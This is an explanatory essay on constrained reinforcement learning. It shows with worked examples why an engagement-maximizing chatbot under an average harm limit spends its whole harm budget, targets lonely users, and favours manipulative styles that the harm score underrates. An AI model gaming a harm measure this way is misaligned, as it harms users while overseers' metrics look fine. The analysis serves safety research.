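# How optimization pushes policies to the edge of a harm constraint

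## Maximizing one thing while limiting harm

Developers can train an AI system to maximize one quantity while keeping another under a limit. Suppose a developer wants people to talk to a chat assistant for longer. Training favors replies that keep the conversation going, and a separate program scores every reply for harm. The developer looks for the most engaging version of the assistant whose average harm score is at or below a chosen limit. Theory predicts that this version's average score will usually be right at the limit, and that the assistant will tend to do the kinds of harm that the program scores too low. It is less clear how far these predictions hold for real systems.

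A policy is the rule, usually a trained model, that determines what a system does in each situation. The reward is the quantity that training maximizes, which is engagement in this example and rated helpfulness in many others. The harm measure is the score that stands in for real harm, and the harm limit is the value this score may not exceed. Researchers usually call measured harm "cost."

Commercial systems resemble the example but don't quite match it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger by optimizing them directly for engagement. In week-long tests on randomly chosen users, the strongest version raised engagement depth, a measure of how much active users do, by 19.4%. Meta handled safety with pass-or-fail checks. Classifiers rejected unsafe messages and replies one at a time, and a new model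 went live only after it passed automated evaluation and a review by testers who tried to make it misbehave. These checks apply to a single reply or a whole model and don't set an average amount of harm that a model may do.

### Two other ways to set the goal

A developer could maximize the user's wellbeing instead. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for at least one widely available mode of this kind, which users would choose and developers would judge by outcomes such as less regret or steady progress toward a goal. Under that objective, a reply that hurts the user lowers the quantity being maximized, so there is no permitted level of harm for the policy to use up. But these outcomes appear days or weeks after a conversation and are hard to observe at scale, so training falls back on plentiful signals such as engagement. Anderson and colleagues would also set explicit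 limits on failures such as unjustified agreement and manipulation.

In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), researchers optimized a chat policy for a mix of user behaviors, chosen so that retaining users earned no reward by itself. They would have stopped the experiment if safety had worsened or if distress or complaints had risen.

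The other alternative is a fixed penalty, which subtracts a constant times the harm score from the reward. Each unit of harm lowers the objective by the same amount, so the policy always has some incentive to reduce harm, and it settles where a little more engagement is no longer worth the added harm. Only a limit creates an edge where the incentive changes abruptly, because it rules out harm above it but gives the policy no incentive to reduce harm below it.

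A developer also can't tell from a penalty's weight how much harm will result. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a language model that should produce no unsafe responses but ends up producing a few in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness, a trade that nobody specified. They also ran a small comparison on a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, and the six largest overshot, raising it to 75% or more. They grant that a finer search may well find a weight that works. A method that adjusts the weight during training hit the target for 15 of the same 20 values, used as step sizes instead of weights.

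Ramirez and colleagues argue for limits, but they think a penalty may work better for soft preferences and for proxies with no clear threshold. A chatbot's harm score can easily be such a proxy, with an arbitrary limit.

### The formal version

The standard model of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a system that moves from situation to situation. In each one the policy picks an action, the action earns a reward, and the next situation follows with probabilities that depend only on the current situation and the action. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word or fragment of a word. The constrained version adds a cost for each action and a limit, *d*, on the total cost that the policy may run up on average. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for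 Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state it in the usual form, which in simplified notation is:

> maximize R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, R(π) is its expected total reward, and C(π) is its expected total harm score. Both totals count later steps somewhat less than earlier ones. The slack, d − C(π), is the unused part of the harm allowance. Methods that solve this problem through trial and reward are called constrained reinforcement learning, or safe reinforcement learning. Fan and colleagues prove that if every policy with the highest possible reward would break the limit, the best policy within the limit has no slack.

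### How the multiplier moves

Training needs some way to turn the limit into pressure on the policy. The usual method puts a weight on harm and adjusts that weight as training goes on. The weight is the multiplier, written λ. At any given moment the policy learns from a combined objective, reward minus λ times harm, and up to this point the method is just a penalty. The difference is that λ moves. In the case of a single limit, the rule that Ramirez and colleagues give comes to this:

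> new λ = old λ + η × (measured harm − d), or zero if the result is negative

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier reacts. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and the step size is 5. With invented numbers, training might go as follows.

| Round | Multiplier in use | Measured harm | Harm minus limit | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | +0.20 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.18 | +0.08 | 1.4 |
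| 3 | 1.4 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.2 |

In round 1 harm carries no penalty, so training optimizes the policy for engagement alone, and its harm score exceeds the limit. The multiplier then rises, and harm falls in round 2 but stays above the limit. By round 3 the policy is safer than the limit requires, so the rule lowers the multiplier. The harm score then rises until it meets the limit and the multiplier stops changing. The method therefore gives up safety beyond the limit in exchange for engagement. Real training makes these adjustments in much smaller steps, alternating between policy and multiplier updates.

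Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, call λ a "shadow price" for harmfulness, a term from economics. They study a language model that is penalized both for harm and for drifting from its original behavior, and they show that raising λ never raises the expected harm score. They can therefore find the right λ by binary search on a small set of prompts, without retraining. The right λ is zero if the model would have stayed within the harm budget anyway, and whenever it is above zero, the expected harm score exactly equals the budget.

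In practice, the multiplier can swing back and forth around the right value, or the whole process can diverge. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing is often a sign that the limit is impossible to meet. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only to average harm above the limit, so harm below the limit still goes unpenalized.

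### Real harm and measured harm

The formula uses a score to estimate harm, and even a small error in the score makes the multiplier wrong. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when the true harm is slightly over the limit and the estimate is slightly under it, the multiplier falls instead of rising. Training tolerates errors in reward much better, because a wrong reward estimate still helps as long as it ranks the actions correctly, whereas a harm estimate has to be on the correct side of the limit.

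Wu and colleagues are concerned with estimating a policy's total score, but the score also differs from the harm itself. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of chatbot behavior, measures behaviors that tend to come before harm, because measuring the harm would require observing users over time. Learned scores also misclassify text. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), an early application of the multiplier method to language models, the cost models' safe-or-unsafe classifications agreed with human labels on roughly 85% to 96% of test cases, depending on the round of training. Pandit and colleagues, who propose a rival cost model, tested the Safe RLHF model on a harmless answer to a novelist, which said that picking a lock takes a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. The model rated the answer unsafe, with a score of 0.80. They attribute the error to trigger words, and the same weakness can cause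 a false acceptance, meaning a harmful output scored as safe, when a harmful reply avoids those words.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general form of this worry: a measure that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people, or a training process, optimize for the measure. This happens because the measure tracked it for ordinary behavior, but optimization makes behavior less ordinary.

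Nie and colleagues ran into this with the twelfth version of Meta's chatbots. Their reward model, a program that predicts which of two replies people will find more engaging, preferred the new version to the old one 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users. Successful versions had typically scored between 50% and 65%. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and the number of people engaging hardly changed. That failure involved the reward measure. A harm measure is different because training under a limit only has to keep it below the limit, not drive it as low as possible.

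### Limits on averages and limits on single outputs

C(π) is an average over everything the policy does, so a very safe reply can offset an unsafe one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their smallest example, any score above zero is unsafe and the average may not exceed zero. A model scores −10 on one prompt and +5 on another, so its average of −2.5 is within the limit even though half of its replies are unsafe. They found the same problem in an actual language model, where nearly half of the responses were unsafe although the average was already under the threshold. Further training under the average limit did not make that model any safer.

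Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that the problem arises even when damage scores cannot be negative. Suppose the limit on average damage is 0.10 and anything above 1 is unacceptable. If 5% of prompts suffer damage of 2 and the rest suffer none, the average is exactly 0.10, which meets the limit. They propose limiting how often damage passes a threshold. In their main experiments, they aimed for no more than 5% of safety examples to worsen by more than 0.1 on their scale. Taken literally, such a rule limits how many cases are bad but not how bad they can be. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) also criticizes the use of averages, but proposes comparing the policy's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model.

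Researchers still limit average harm mainly because an average is tractable. *Safe RLHF* starts with a limit on every response, then replaces it with a limit on the average because ordinary reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that every possible response is safe.

A limit on single outputs is easier to impose with a filter after training. The system in *MultiRisk* (2025) scores each reply on several risks and returns "Sorry, I can't answer that" if any score exceeds its threshold. The thresholds come from overall risk budgets, so one system can have both a cutoff for each reply and a limit on risk across all replies.

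### Three meanings of "the edge"

To say that a policy sits at the edge of a harm limit can mean quite different things.

Saying that a policy is at the edge of the constraint can mean that its expected harm score equals the limit, *d*. This can be true even if no single reply looks suspicious. Checking it requires comparing the mean score over a large sample of the policy's behavior with *d*.

The claim that optimization pushes a policy to the edge of a harm constraint can mean that individual outputs score just under a cutoff. If a filter blocks every reply that scores above 0.50, an unusually large number of replies would score 0.48 or 0.49. The mean score wouldn't show this, so a researcher would have to look at the distribution of scores near the cutoff.

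Saying that a behavior is near the edge can also mean that it closely resembles something a rule forbids, whatever its harm score. Suppose a companion chatbot may not ask users to stay, and it starts asking one more interesting question each time somebody says goodbye. This is called the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the behavior most like a forbidden one that the prohibition does not cover. Spotting it requires judging what the behavior does, and the harm score may not help at all.

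Each of the three can happen without the others, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Under an average limit of 0.10, a policy that scores 0 on nine replies out of ten and 1 on the tenth uses the whole allowance, yet no reply scores near 0.50. Behind a filter, a policy can produce a few replies at 0.49 among thousands at zero, which leaves nearly all of an average allowance unused. The chatbot with the endless questions might score zero on every reply.

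## Why the best policy uses up the harm allowance

There is a short proof that a policy's average harm score will end up equal to the limit. As an example, suppose a chat assistant can hold a conversation in one of three styles, and the limit on average harm is 0.10.

| Style | Engagement | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0 |
| Warm | 2 | 0.05 |
| Clingy | 5 | 0.30 |

An assistant that is always warm gets 2 units of engagement and uses only half of the harm allowance. Always being clingy would break the limit, but the assistant can increase engagement by being clingy in some conversations. Each extra percentage point of clingy conversations adds 0.0025 to the average harm, so the assistant can be clingy in up to 20% of conversations without exceeding the limit of 0.10. At 20%, its average engagement is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6, the most that any policy can get under this limit.

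A policy can use up the allowance without being the best one. An assistant that is clingy a third of the time and plain otherwise also averages exactly 0.10 harm, but earns only 2.33.

### The proof

Fan and colleagues prove the general result by contradiction. They assume that some policy satisfies the limit, and that every policy with the highest possible reward breaks it. Let π\* be a best policy within the limit, and suppose that it causes less harm than the limit allows.

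1. Take any policy with the highest possible reward and call it π₁. It breaks the limit, by assumption.
2. π₁ earns strictly more than π\*. If they earned the same, π\* would be a reward-maximizing policy within the limit, and the assumption rules that out.
3. Mix a small share *t* of π₁ into π\*. The mixture's reward is (1 − *t*) R(π\*) + *t* R(π₁), which is higher than R(π\*) for any *t* above zero.
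4. The mixture's harm is (1 − *t*) C(π\*) + *t* C(π₁). This stays within the limit as long as *t* is at most (*d* − C(π\*)) / (C(π₁) − C(π\*)). Because π\* has slack, that number is above zero.
5. So some mixture satisfies the limit and earns more than π\*, which contradicts the claim that π\* was best. A best policy therefore has no slack.

For the assistant that is always warm, the formula in step 4 gives 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%, the same share as before.

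Steps 3 and 4 rely on a mixture's reward and harm being weighted averages of those of the policies in it. This is obvious for separate conversations, but less obvious for a system whose actions change what happens next. Fan and colleagues handle this with the occupancy measure, which records the share of time a policy spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting somewhat less. Total reward and total harm are weighted sums of these shares, so mixing the shares mixes the totals in the same proportion. Every such mixture is also the occupancy measure of an actual policy. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) calculates how often that policy should take an action in a given situation by dividing the share of time spent there taking that action by the total share of time spent there.

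Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) proved an earlier version of the result as a lemma in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They call a problem "tempting" if some policy earns more than the best permitted one, and they show that every such policy breaks the limit. Their proof mixes two policies by flipping a biased coin once at the start, then following either the tempting policy or the permitted one to the end. This requires policies that can remember the flip, which the version with occupancy measures does not. Liu and colleagues wanted the lemma because they were studying attacks on a robot's sensors, and a policy with no slack can break the limit when its observations are slightly wrong.

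### The multiplier as a price

The same conclusion follows from the multiplier. The link is a standard result called complementary slackness, which Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, prove in a few lines. For the harm limit it reads:

> λ\* × (d − C(π\*)) = 0

Here λ\* is the right multiplier. Either it is zero or the slack is zero, and both can be.

To see why, suppose a developer drops the limit and instead subtracts λ from a policy's reward for each unit of harm above *d*, and adds λ for each unit below it. Any policy that met the limit scores at least its original reward, so the best score can't be lower than the best reward under the limit. λ\* is the value of λ that makes this best score as low as possible. If this minimum equals the best reward under the limit, π\*'s score can't include a bonus for slack, because it would then exceed the best score. So either π\* has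 no slack or λ\* is zero. When the limit binds, λ\* can't be zero, because π\* would then have the highest reward of all policies, including those that break the limit.

In the example, the right penalty is 12 per unit of harm. The warm style is then worth 2 − 12 × 0.05 = 1.4, the clingy style is worth 5 − 12 × 0.30 = 1.4, and the plain style is worth 1. Adding 12 × 0.10 for the allowance to the highest value, 1.4, gives 2.6. No policy within the limit can score higher than that, and the 80/20 mixture reaches it.

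The argument requires the two best scores to be equal, which they aren't in every optimization problem. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that they are equal in constrained reinforcement learning when the developer can choose from a broad class of policies, and nearly equal when the policy is a sufficiently flexible trained model.

The multiplier is also the reward gained per unit of loosening when the limit is loosened slightly. In the example, raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 raises the best engagement from 2.60 to 2.72, a gain 12 times the increase in the limit. The multiplier's value depends on where the limit is set.

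| Limit | Best policy | Engagement | Harm | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60% plain, 40% warm | 1.4 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 80% warm, 20% clingy | 2.6 | 0.10 | 12 |
| 0.20 | 40% warm, 60% clingy | 3.8 | 0.20 | 12 |
| 0.40 | always clingy | 5.0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The optimal multiplier can rise much more steeply than this as the budget tightens. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), where an algorithm learns which controller to use, tightening an error budget fourfold, from 2 cm to 0.5 cm, raised the multiplier from 0.11 to 6.04. In a second task, with a budget measured in kelvin-hours per day, a 15-fold tightening raised it only from 0.10 to 0.34.

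Experiments with simulated robots and game agents mostly show that tighter limits lower reward. *HASARD* (2025) found this for one standard method, and in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a smaller budget generally led to the same or lower reward. In the piano-playing tasks of *OmniPiano* (2026), however, one of two methods did not consistently improve when the limit was looser.

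### Turning slack into reward

The boundary theorem compares finished policies. Fan and colleagues also work out what a policy with slack can gain from one small adjustment. A trained model has many adjustable numbers, and for reward and harm alike there is a direction of change that raises it fastest, called its gradient. If the two gradients point at least partly the same way, a small step that raises harm also raises reward. For a step that uses a fraction β of the slack, the gain is approximately

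> β × slack × (g_R · g_C) / |g_C|²

where g_R and g_C are the gradients of reward and harm. The last factor works as a local exchange rate between harm and reward. For the assistant that is always warm, shifting conversations toward the clingy style has an exchange rate of 12. Spending half of its 0.05 slack therefore gains 0.5 × 0.05 × 12 = 0.30, and takes it to an engagement of 2.30 and a harm of 0.075.

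The approximation holds only when the slack is small compared with how sharply the two gradients change. If the gradients point in opposing directions, the same step loses reward. Fan and colleagues therefore warn against using slack alone to measure lost reward.

### Where the harm falls

Under the best policy in the example, the average harm is 0.10, but four-fifths of conversations score 0.05 and the remaining fifth score 0.30, three times the limit. That fifth accounts for 60% of all measured harm and for all of the increase in harm over an assistant that is always warm.

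The average is also the same however the clingy conversations are distributed among users. The assistant could pick a style for each conversation, so that every user occasionally gets a clingy one, or pick once per user, as in the coin-flip proof, so that one user in five gets only clingy conversations.

A policy that can tell users apart can get more engagement by choosing which users receive the clingy style. Suppose a fifth of users are lonely, and the clingy style produces 9 units of engagement with them and 4 with everybody else, which still averages 5. The best policy is then clingy with every lonely user and warm with all the others. Average harm is still 0.10, and engagement rises from 2.6 to 3.4. The optimization concentrates harm on the users with whom each unit of harm produces the most engagement, and these may well be the people the developer would most want to protect.

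This policy doesn't randomize at all, which is close to the general pattern. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) reports a result by Feinberg and Shwartz that, with one limit and a fixed starting point, there is a best policy that randomizes in at most one situation, and only between two actions there. So in a system with many situations, a harmful behavior that looks occasional on average may happen every time in particular situations.

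*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes turning the remaining budget into a threshold for each action. In the example, a fixed threshold of 0.10 per conversation would rule out the clingy style, so the assistant would always be warm, with engagement of 2 and an average harm of 0.05. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* describes risk measures that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. One of them averages only the worst part of the distribution. Without that threshold, it would be 0.30 for the worst fifth of the example's conversations.

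### When the best policy leaves slack

The theorem applies only if the limit binds. With a limit of 0.40, the best assistant is always clingy and leaves 0.10 unused. Liu and colleagues point out that such a problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, since the developer can maximize reward and ignore the limit.

The best policy can also leave some of the harm allowance unused if a low-harm style is just as engaging as the clingy one. Suppose a developer finds a funny style with an engagement of 5 and a harm score of 0.02. It ties with the clingy style for the highest engagement, so an assistant that is always funny maximizes reward while leaving most of the allowance unused. But the tie has to be exact. If the funny style has an engagement of 4.9, the best policy is clingy in about 29% of conversations, and its average harm is back at 0.10. Compared with always being funny, that is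 five times the harm for about 0.6% more engagement. With a fixed penalty of even 1 per unit of harm, the best policy would still be funny all the time.

The theorem requires the most rewarding policies to exceed the harm limit, but reward and harm don't have to rise together everywhere. For example, dropping a rude style that was both dull and harmful would raise engagement and lower harm, so the best policy wouldn't use it. If safer conversations were always more engaging, the most engaging policy would also be the safest. It would meet any limit that some policy could meet, so no such limit would bind.

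If the choice of policies is restricted, the best one may not use up the harm allowance. An assistant that has to use one style for everybody will be warm and leave half its allowance unused. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that the best policy without randomness can fall short of the optimum by as much as the whole gap between the best and worst policies. The post also explains why a company might accept this loss. If what each customer sees is chosen at random, the company will struggle to explain or answer for the result. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so they can easily mix styles, but they are still limited by what the network can represent and what training can find. Fan and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when the trained model can reach the same best reward as an unrestricted policy, but they don't claim it for every network.

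Training can also stop in the wrong place. In the example, the best response is to be always warm if the multiplier is slightly above 12, and always clingy if it is slightly below. At exactly 12, every mixture of the two scores the same, so even the right multiplier doesn't determine the right mixture. Under the update rule, each warm round lowers the multiplier by 0.05 times the step size, and each clingy round raises it by 0.20 times the step size. If the policy fully adapts in every round, training settles into about four warm rounds for each clingy one. This gives the right mixture on average over time, but the policy in any given round is either always warm or always clingy. A developer who stops training and releases the current version therefore gets an assistant that either leaves part of the harm allowance unused or does three times the permitted harm.

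Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in a task where an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, which it can't learn to do under any fixed weighting of the goals. They prove that the method still meets the requirements in the long run and comes close to the best reward, provided the multiplier keeps updating while the system is in use. Large networks change gradually, which should reduce the swings. Some methods are overly cautious instead. In the simulated navigation task of Fan and colleagues, both rival methods settled well inside the limit.

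Language-model training usually has a further feature that can leave slack, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) derives the best policy under such a penalty and a safety constraint. With harm in place of the paper's safety score, the formula is:

> new probability ∝ starting probability × exp((reward − λ × harm) / β)

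Here β is the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the β used for slack above. Suppose the starting model is plain in 70% of conversations, warm in 25% and clingy in 5%.

| Penalty strength β | Harm without a limit | Harm under the limit | Multiplier | Plain / warm / clingy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0 | 47% / 28% / 25% |
| 1 | 0.208 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 42% / 30% / 28% |

The stronger penalty keeps the model too close to its starting point to reach the limit. With the weaker penalty, the model uses the full harm allowance, because the mixing argument also applies to reward minus the penalty. The model still uses the plain style in some conversations, and because those are harmless, the limit allows more clingy ones, 28% compared with 20% in the original example. The penalty also removes the ties. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*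 (2024) shows that the constrained problem becomes unconstrained once the optimal multiplier is known, so a developer can compute the multiplier first and then train once.

### Slack as lost reward

Developers of these methods often treat unused harm allowance as a drawback. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes a robot that can fall back on a cautious route around obstacles. This route keeps the robot safe but "sacrifices performance", and training encourages the robot to beat it where it can. Fan and colleagues go further by scoring methods on the distance between measured harm and the limit, with a smaller distance counting as better whether harm is above or below the limit. As far as they know, nobody in the field had reported that distance before, and many other papers still present lower harm at equal reward as an improvement.

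The paper's algorithm is designed to steer measured harm toward the limit. Part of each update lowers harm when it is above the limit and raises it when it is below. The proof that harm converges to the limit doesn't assume that the limit binds. So if the most rewarding policy were already below the limit, the idealized method would raise measured harm without increasing reward.

Using the whole budget is reasonable if somebody has judged that much harm acceptable, as with wear on a machine, but it is harder to defend if the limit is arbitrary.

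### Measured harm only

The proof works for any score whose average the developer limits, whether or not the score measures harm. If a developer limited replies to an average of 100 words, and all the most engaging policies exceeded that limit, the best permitted policy would average exactly 100 words.

Real harm can therefore be above or below the limit. The best policy in the example has a measured average harm of 0.10. If clingy conversations do twice as much harm as their score of 0.30 indicates, and the other scores are accurate, the policy's real average is 0.16. If they do half as much harm as their score indicates, it is 0.07.

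## Why errors in the harm measure get selected

Every harm measure overestimates the harm of some behaviors and underestimates the harm of others. These errors may cancel over a large sample of ordinary conversations, but they usually don't for the policy that training produces. Under a limit on measured harm, underrated behavior uses up less of the limit than it should and overrated behavior uses up more, so training favors the underrated behavior.

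Suppose the chat assistant from the earlier example has a fourth style, wistful. In this style, it never asks users to stay, so its harm score is low. But it keeps mentioning how quiet things will be after they leave, which does as much harm as the clingy style.

| Style | Engagement | Measured harm | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wistful | 4.8 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
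| Clingy | 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the limit of 0.10, the best policy is now wistful in five-sixths of conversations and clingy in the rest. Its engagement is 4.83, its measured harm is 0.10 and its true harm is 0.30. This looks like a success to the developer, because engagement has risen from 2.6 to 4.83 with no change in measured harm. The multiplier has also dropped from 12 to 0.83, as if the limit now barely reduced engagement.

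Testing the harm measure before training might not have revealed the problem. If one in a thousand conversations is wistful for the mostly plain starting model in the earlier example, the score understates that model's average harm by 0.00024, which is less than 1% of the total, but it understates the trained policy's average harm by 0.20.

The problem remains even when the errors average zero. Suppose we add a teasing style that is as engaging as the wistful one, with a true harm of 0.06 and a score of 0.30, which brings the average error for the five styles to zero. The best policy under these scores never uses the teasing style, because the clingy style has the same score and is more engaging. With accurate scores, the best policy would tease in five-sixths of conversations and be clingy in the rest. Its engagement would still be 4.83, and its true harm would be 0.10.

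A policy's true harm is its measured harm plus the average underestimate over the conversations it has. The unmeasured harm therefore depends on how much the measure underestimates a behavior's harm and how often the policy uses that behavior. In the four-style example, both the underestimate and the policy's use of the wistful style grow as that style's harm score falls.

| Score of the wistful style | Best policy | Engagement | True harm |
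|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (accurate) | 80% warm, 20% clingy | 2.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 75% warm, 25% wistful | 2.70 | 0.11 |
| 0.15 | 33% plain, 67% wistful | 3.53 | 0.20 |
| 0.06 | 83% wistful, 17% clingy | 4.83 | 0.30 |

### The optimizer's curse

A closely related problem occurs in decision analysis. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average, because the option that looks best is often one whose value they overestimated.

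*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints a simple example. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is the expected disappointment from choosing that option. The expected disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

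Expected disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, because when one is clearly better, the analyst usually picks it for that reason rather than because of an error in its estimate. But the disappointment falls more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought as the options move further apart. Their paper put it at 0.22 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart, and *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised that figure to 0.54. When the spacing is three standard deviations, it is 0.07.

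For costs the curse runs the other way, and the lowest estimate tends to be too low. If ĉ is the estimated cost of an option and *c* its true cost, then

> E[min ĉ] ≤ min c

where E is the average over possible errors. To see why, take the option with the lowest true cost. The lowest estimate can't be higher than the estimate for this option, which is right on average, so the lowest estimate averages at most the lowest true cost. Wu and colleagues use this result to explain why a policy trained to reduce estimated harm tends to have its harm underestimated, which they also observed in simulated robots. Building contracts have the same problem, because the lowest bid often comes from a bidder who underestimated the job.

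Requiring estimates to fall within a limit also selects for errors, even if nobody picks the lowest estimate. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer’s Curse*, points out that people on average overvalue an option they choose because its estimate cleared a threshold, even if they compared it with nothing else. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) applies the argument to a budget. A planner who considers only strategies whose estimated cost is within the budget will disproportionately keep those whose cost they underestimated, and can therefore recommend one that exceeds the budget.

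Estimation errors can have worse consequences under a harm limit than in ordinary decision analysis. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that, despite the curse, picking the option with the highest estimate may still be the best anyone can do, and the mistake is to believe the estimate. Under a harm limit, underestimating an option's harm can also change the decision, by admitting an option that an accurate estimate would have excluded.

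### Searching through twenty variants

Suppose a developer trains 20 variants of the assistant and will release one only if its measured harm is at most 0.10. All 20 have a true harm of 0.15, so none should pass. The developer estimates each variant's harm from a sample of conversations, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05.

A variant passes if measurement error lowers its score by at least one standard deviation, which has a probability of 0.16. The probability that at least one of the 20 passes is 1 − 0.84²⁰, or 0.97. On average, about three pass, with an average score of 0.074, half their true harm. Even though the measure is unbiased and the test catches a bad variant 84% of the time, the developer will almost certainly end up with a bad variant to release.

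Quadrupling the number of conversations per variant halves the standard deviation of the errors and lowers the probability that at least one variant passes from 97% to 37%. But more data doesn't remove the bias altogether. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that the probability of being at least slightly too optimistic doesn't go to zero as the sample grows, which is why researchers usually look at the probability of being wrong by more than some chosen amount.

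### Limiting a score and pushing it to the extreme

A developer who worries about harm could instead release the variant with the lowest harm score. The lowest score averages 0.057 among the same 20 variants and 0.013 among 200, although every variant still has a true harm of 0.15. The winning score therefore understates the true harm more as the developer tries more variants. A limit on the harm score doesn't have this effect if engagement is unrelated to the errors. The most engaging variant that passes then has an average score of about 0.074 whether the developer tried 20 variants or 200.

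Once a variant meets the limit, selection no longer favors a lower harm score, but it still favors higher engagement. With 200 variants, about 32 pass instead of three, and the developer picks the most engaging of them. Each is a false acceptance, and a longer search finds more engaging ones. The same can happen when a language model writes many answers and a program picks the best one that passes a safety filter. Researchers call this safety hacking.

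How much this matters depends on whether engagement correlates with harm. Suppose ten of the 20 variants have a true harm of 0.05, the other ten have 0.15, and the measurement error is the same size as before. If engagement is independent of harm, the most engaging variant that passes is harmful about 15% of the time. If every harmful variant is more engaging than every safe one, that rises to 82%, because a harmful variant is selected whenever at least one passes by mistake. Choosing the variant with the lowest harm score would release a harmful one only about 1% of the time in either case, but it would ignore engagement.

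In the 82% case, the limit behaves much like a maximized score. All behaviors at the limit have the same measured harm, so the measure most underestimates those with the most true harm. If engagement rises with true harm, choosing the most engaging behavior at the limit means choosing the one with the largest underestimate. A limit also behaves like a maximized score when it is so strict that hardly any behavior has true harm low enough to meet it.

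A limit on measured harm is safer when many engaging variants really are within it, particularly if the measure occasionally fails badly. Suppose an error gives one very harmful variant a harm score far below zero. A developer who picks the variant with the lowest score will always pick that one. If the developer instead picks the most engaging variant that meets the limit, the harmful one is chosen only if it is more engaging than all the others that pass.

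Recent theorems on Goodhart's law concern scores that are maximized. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarizes them in terms of tails, meaning how common extreme values are. If the true goal has a heavier tail than the score's error, very high scores mostly reflect real quality, and optimizing the score keeps helping. If the error has the heavier tail, very high scores mostly reflect error, and further optimization becomes useless or even harmful. Maier and colleagues judge the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since nobody can measure the tails in advance, but the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. The theorems are also more relevant to the reward, which training pushes to extremes, than to a harm score kept under a limit.

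### Optimal designs and small data errors

An optimal solution can badly violate its limits when the data behind it are slightly wrong. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested this on linear programs, which maximize or minimize a weighted sum of quantities while keeping other weighted sums within limits. They solved 90 problems from NETLIB, a standard test library, then slightly changed the coefficients that were probably inexact and checked whether each solution still met its limits. With changes of just 0.01%, the solutions to 13 of the 90 problems broke some limit by more than 50%, and six of those broke one by more than 100%.

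*Robust Optimization*, by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, examines PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint requires a sum to be at least 23.4, and the optimal solution makes it exactly 23.4, to the precision of the computer. One term contributes about 104,958 and the others about −104,935. The coefficients of those other terms describe things like industrial processes and are probably known to only three or four digits. If they are off by 0.1%, the sum can fall short by about 105, or 450% of the required value. With random errors of up to 0.1%, the solution breaks the constraint half the time, and by more than 150% in 18% of cases.

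Any solution that sits exactly on a limit should break it about half the time, since a small symmetric error is as likely to push it over as to pull it back. The violations are large because the solution depends on two huge numbers almost canceling. Neither effect involves selection, because the researchers drew the errors after fixing the solution. When somebody optimizes with numbers that already contain errors, the failure rate can be much higher than half. In the 20-variant example, every variant that passes breaks the limit.

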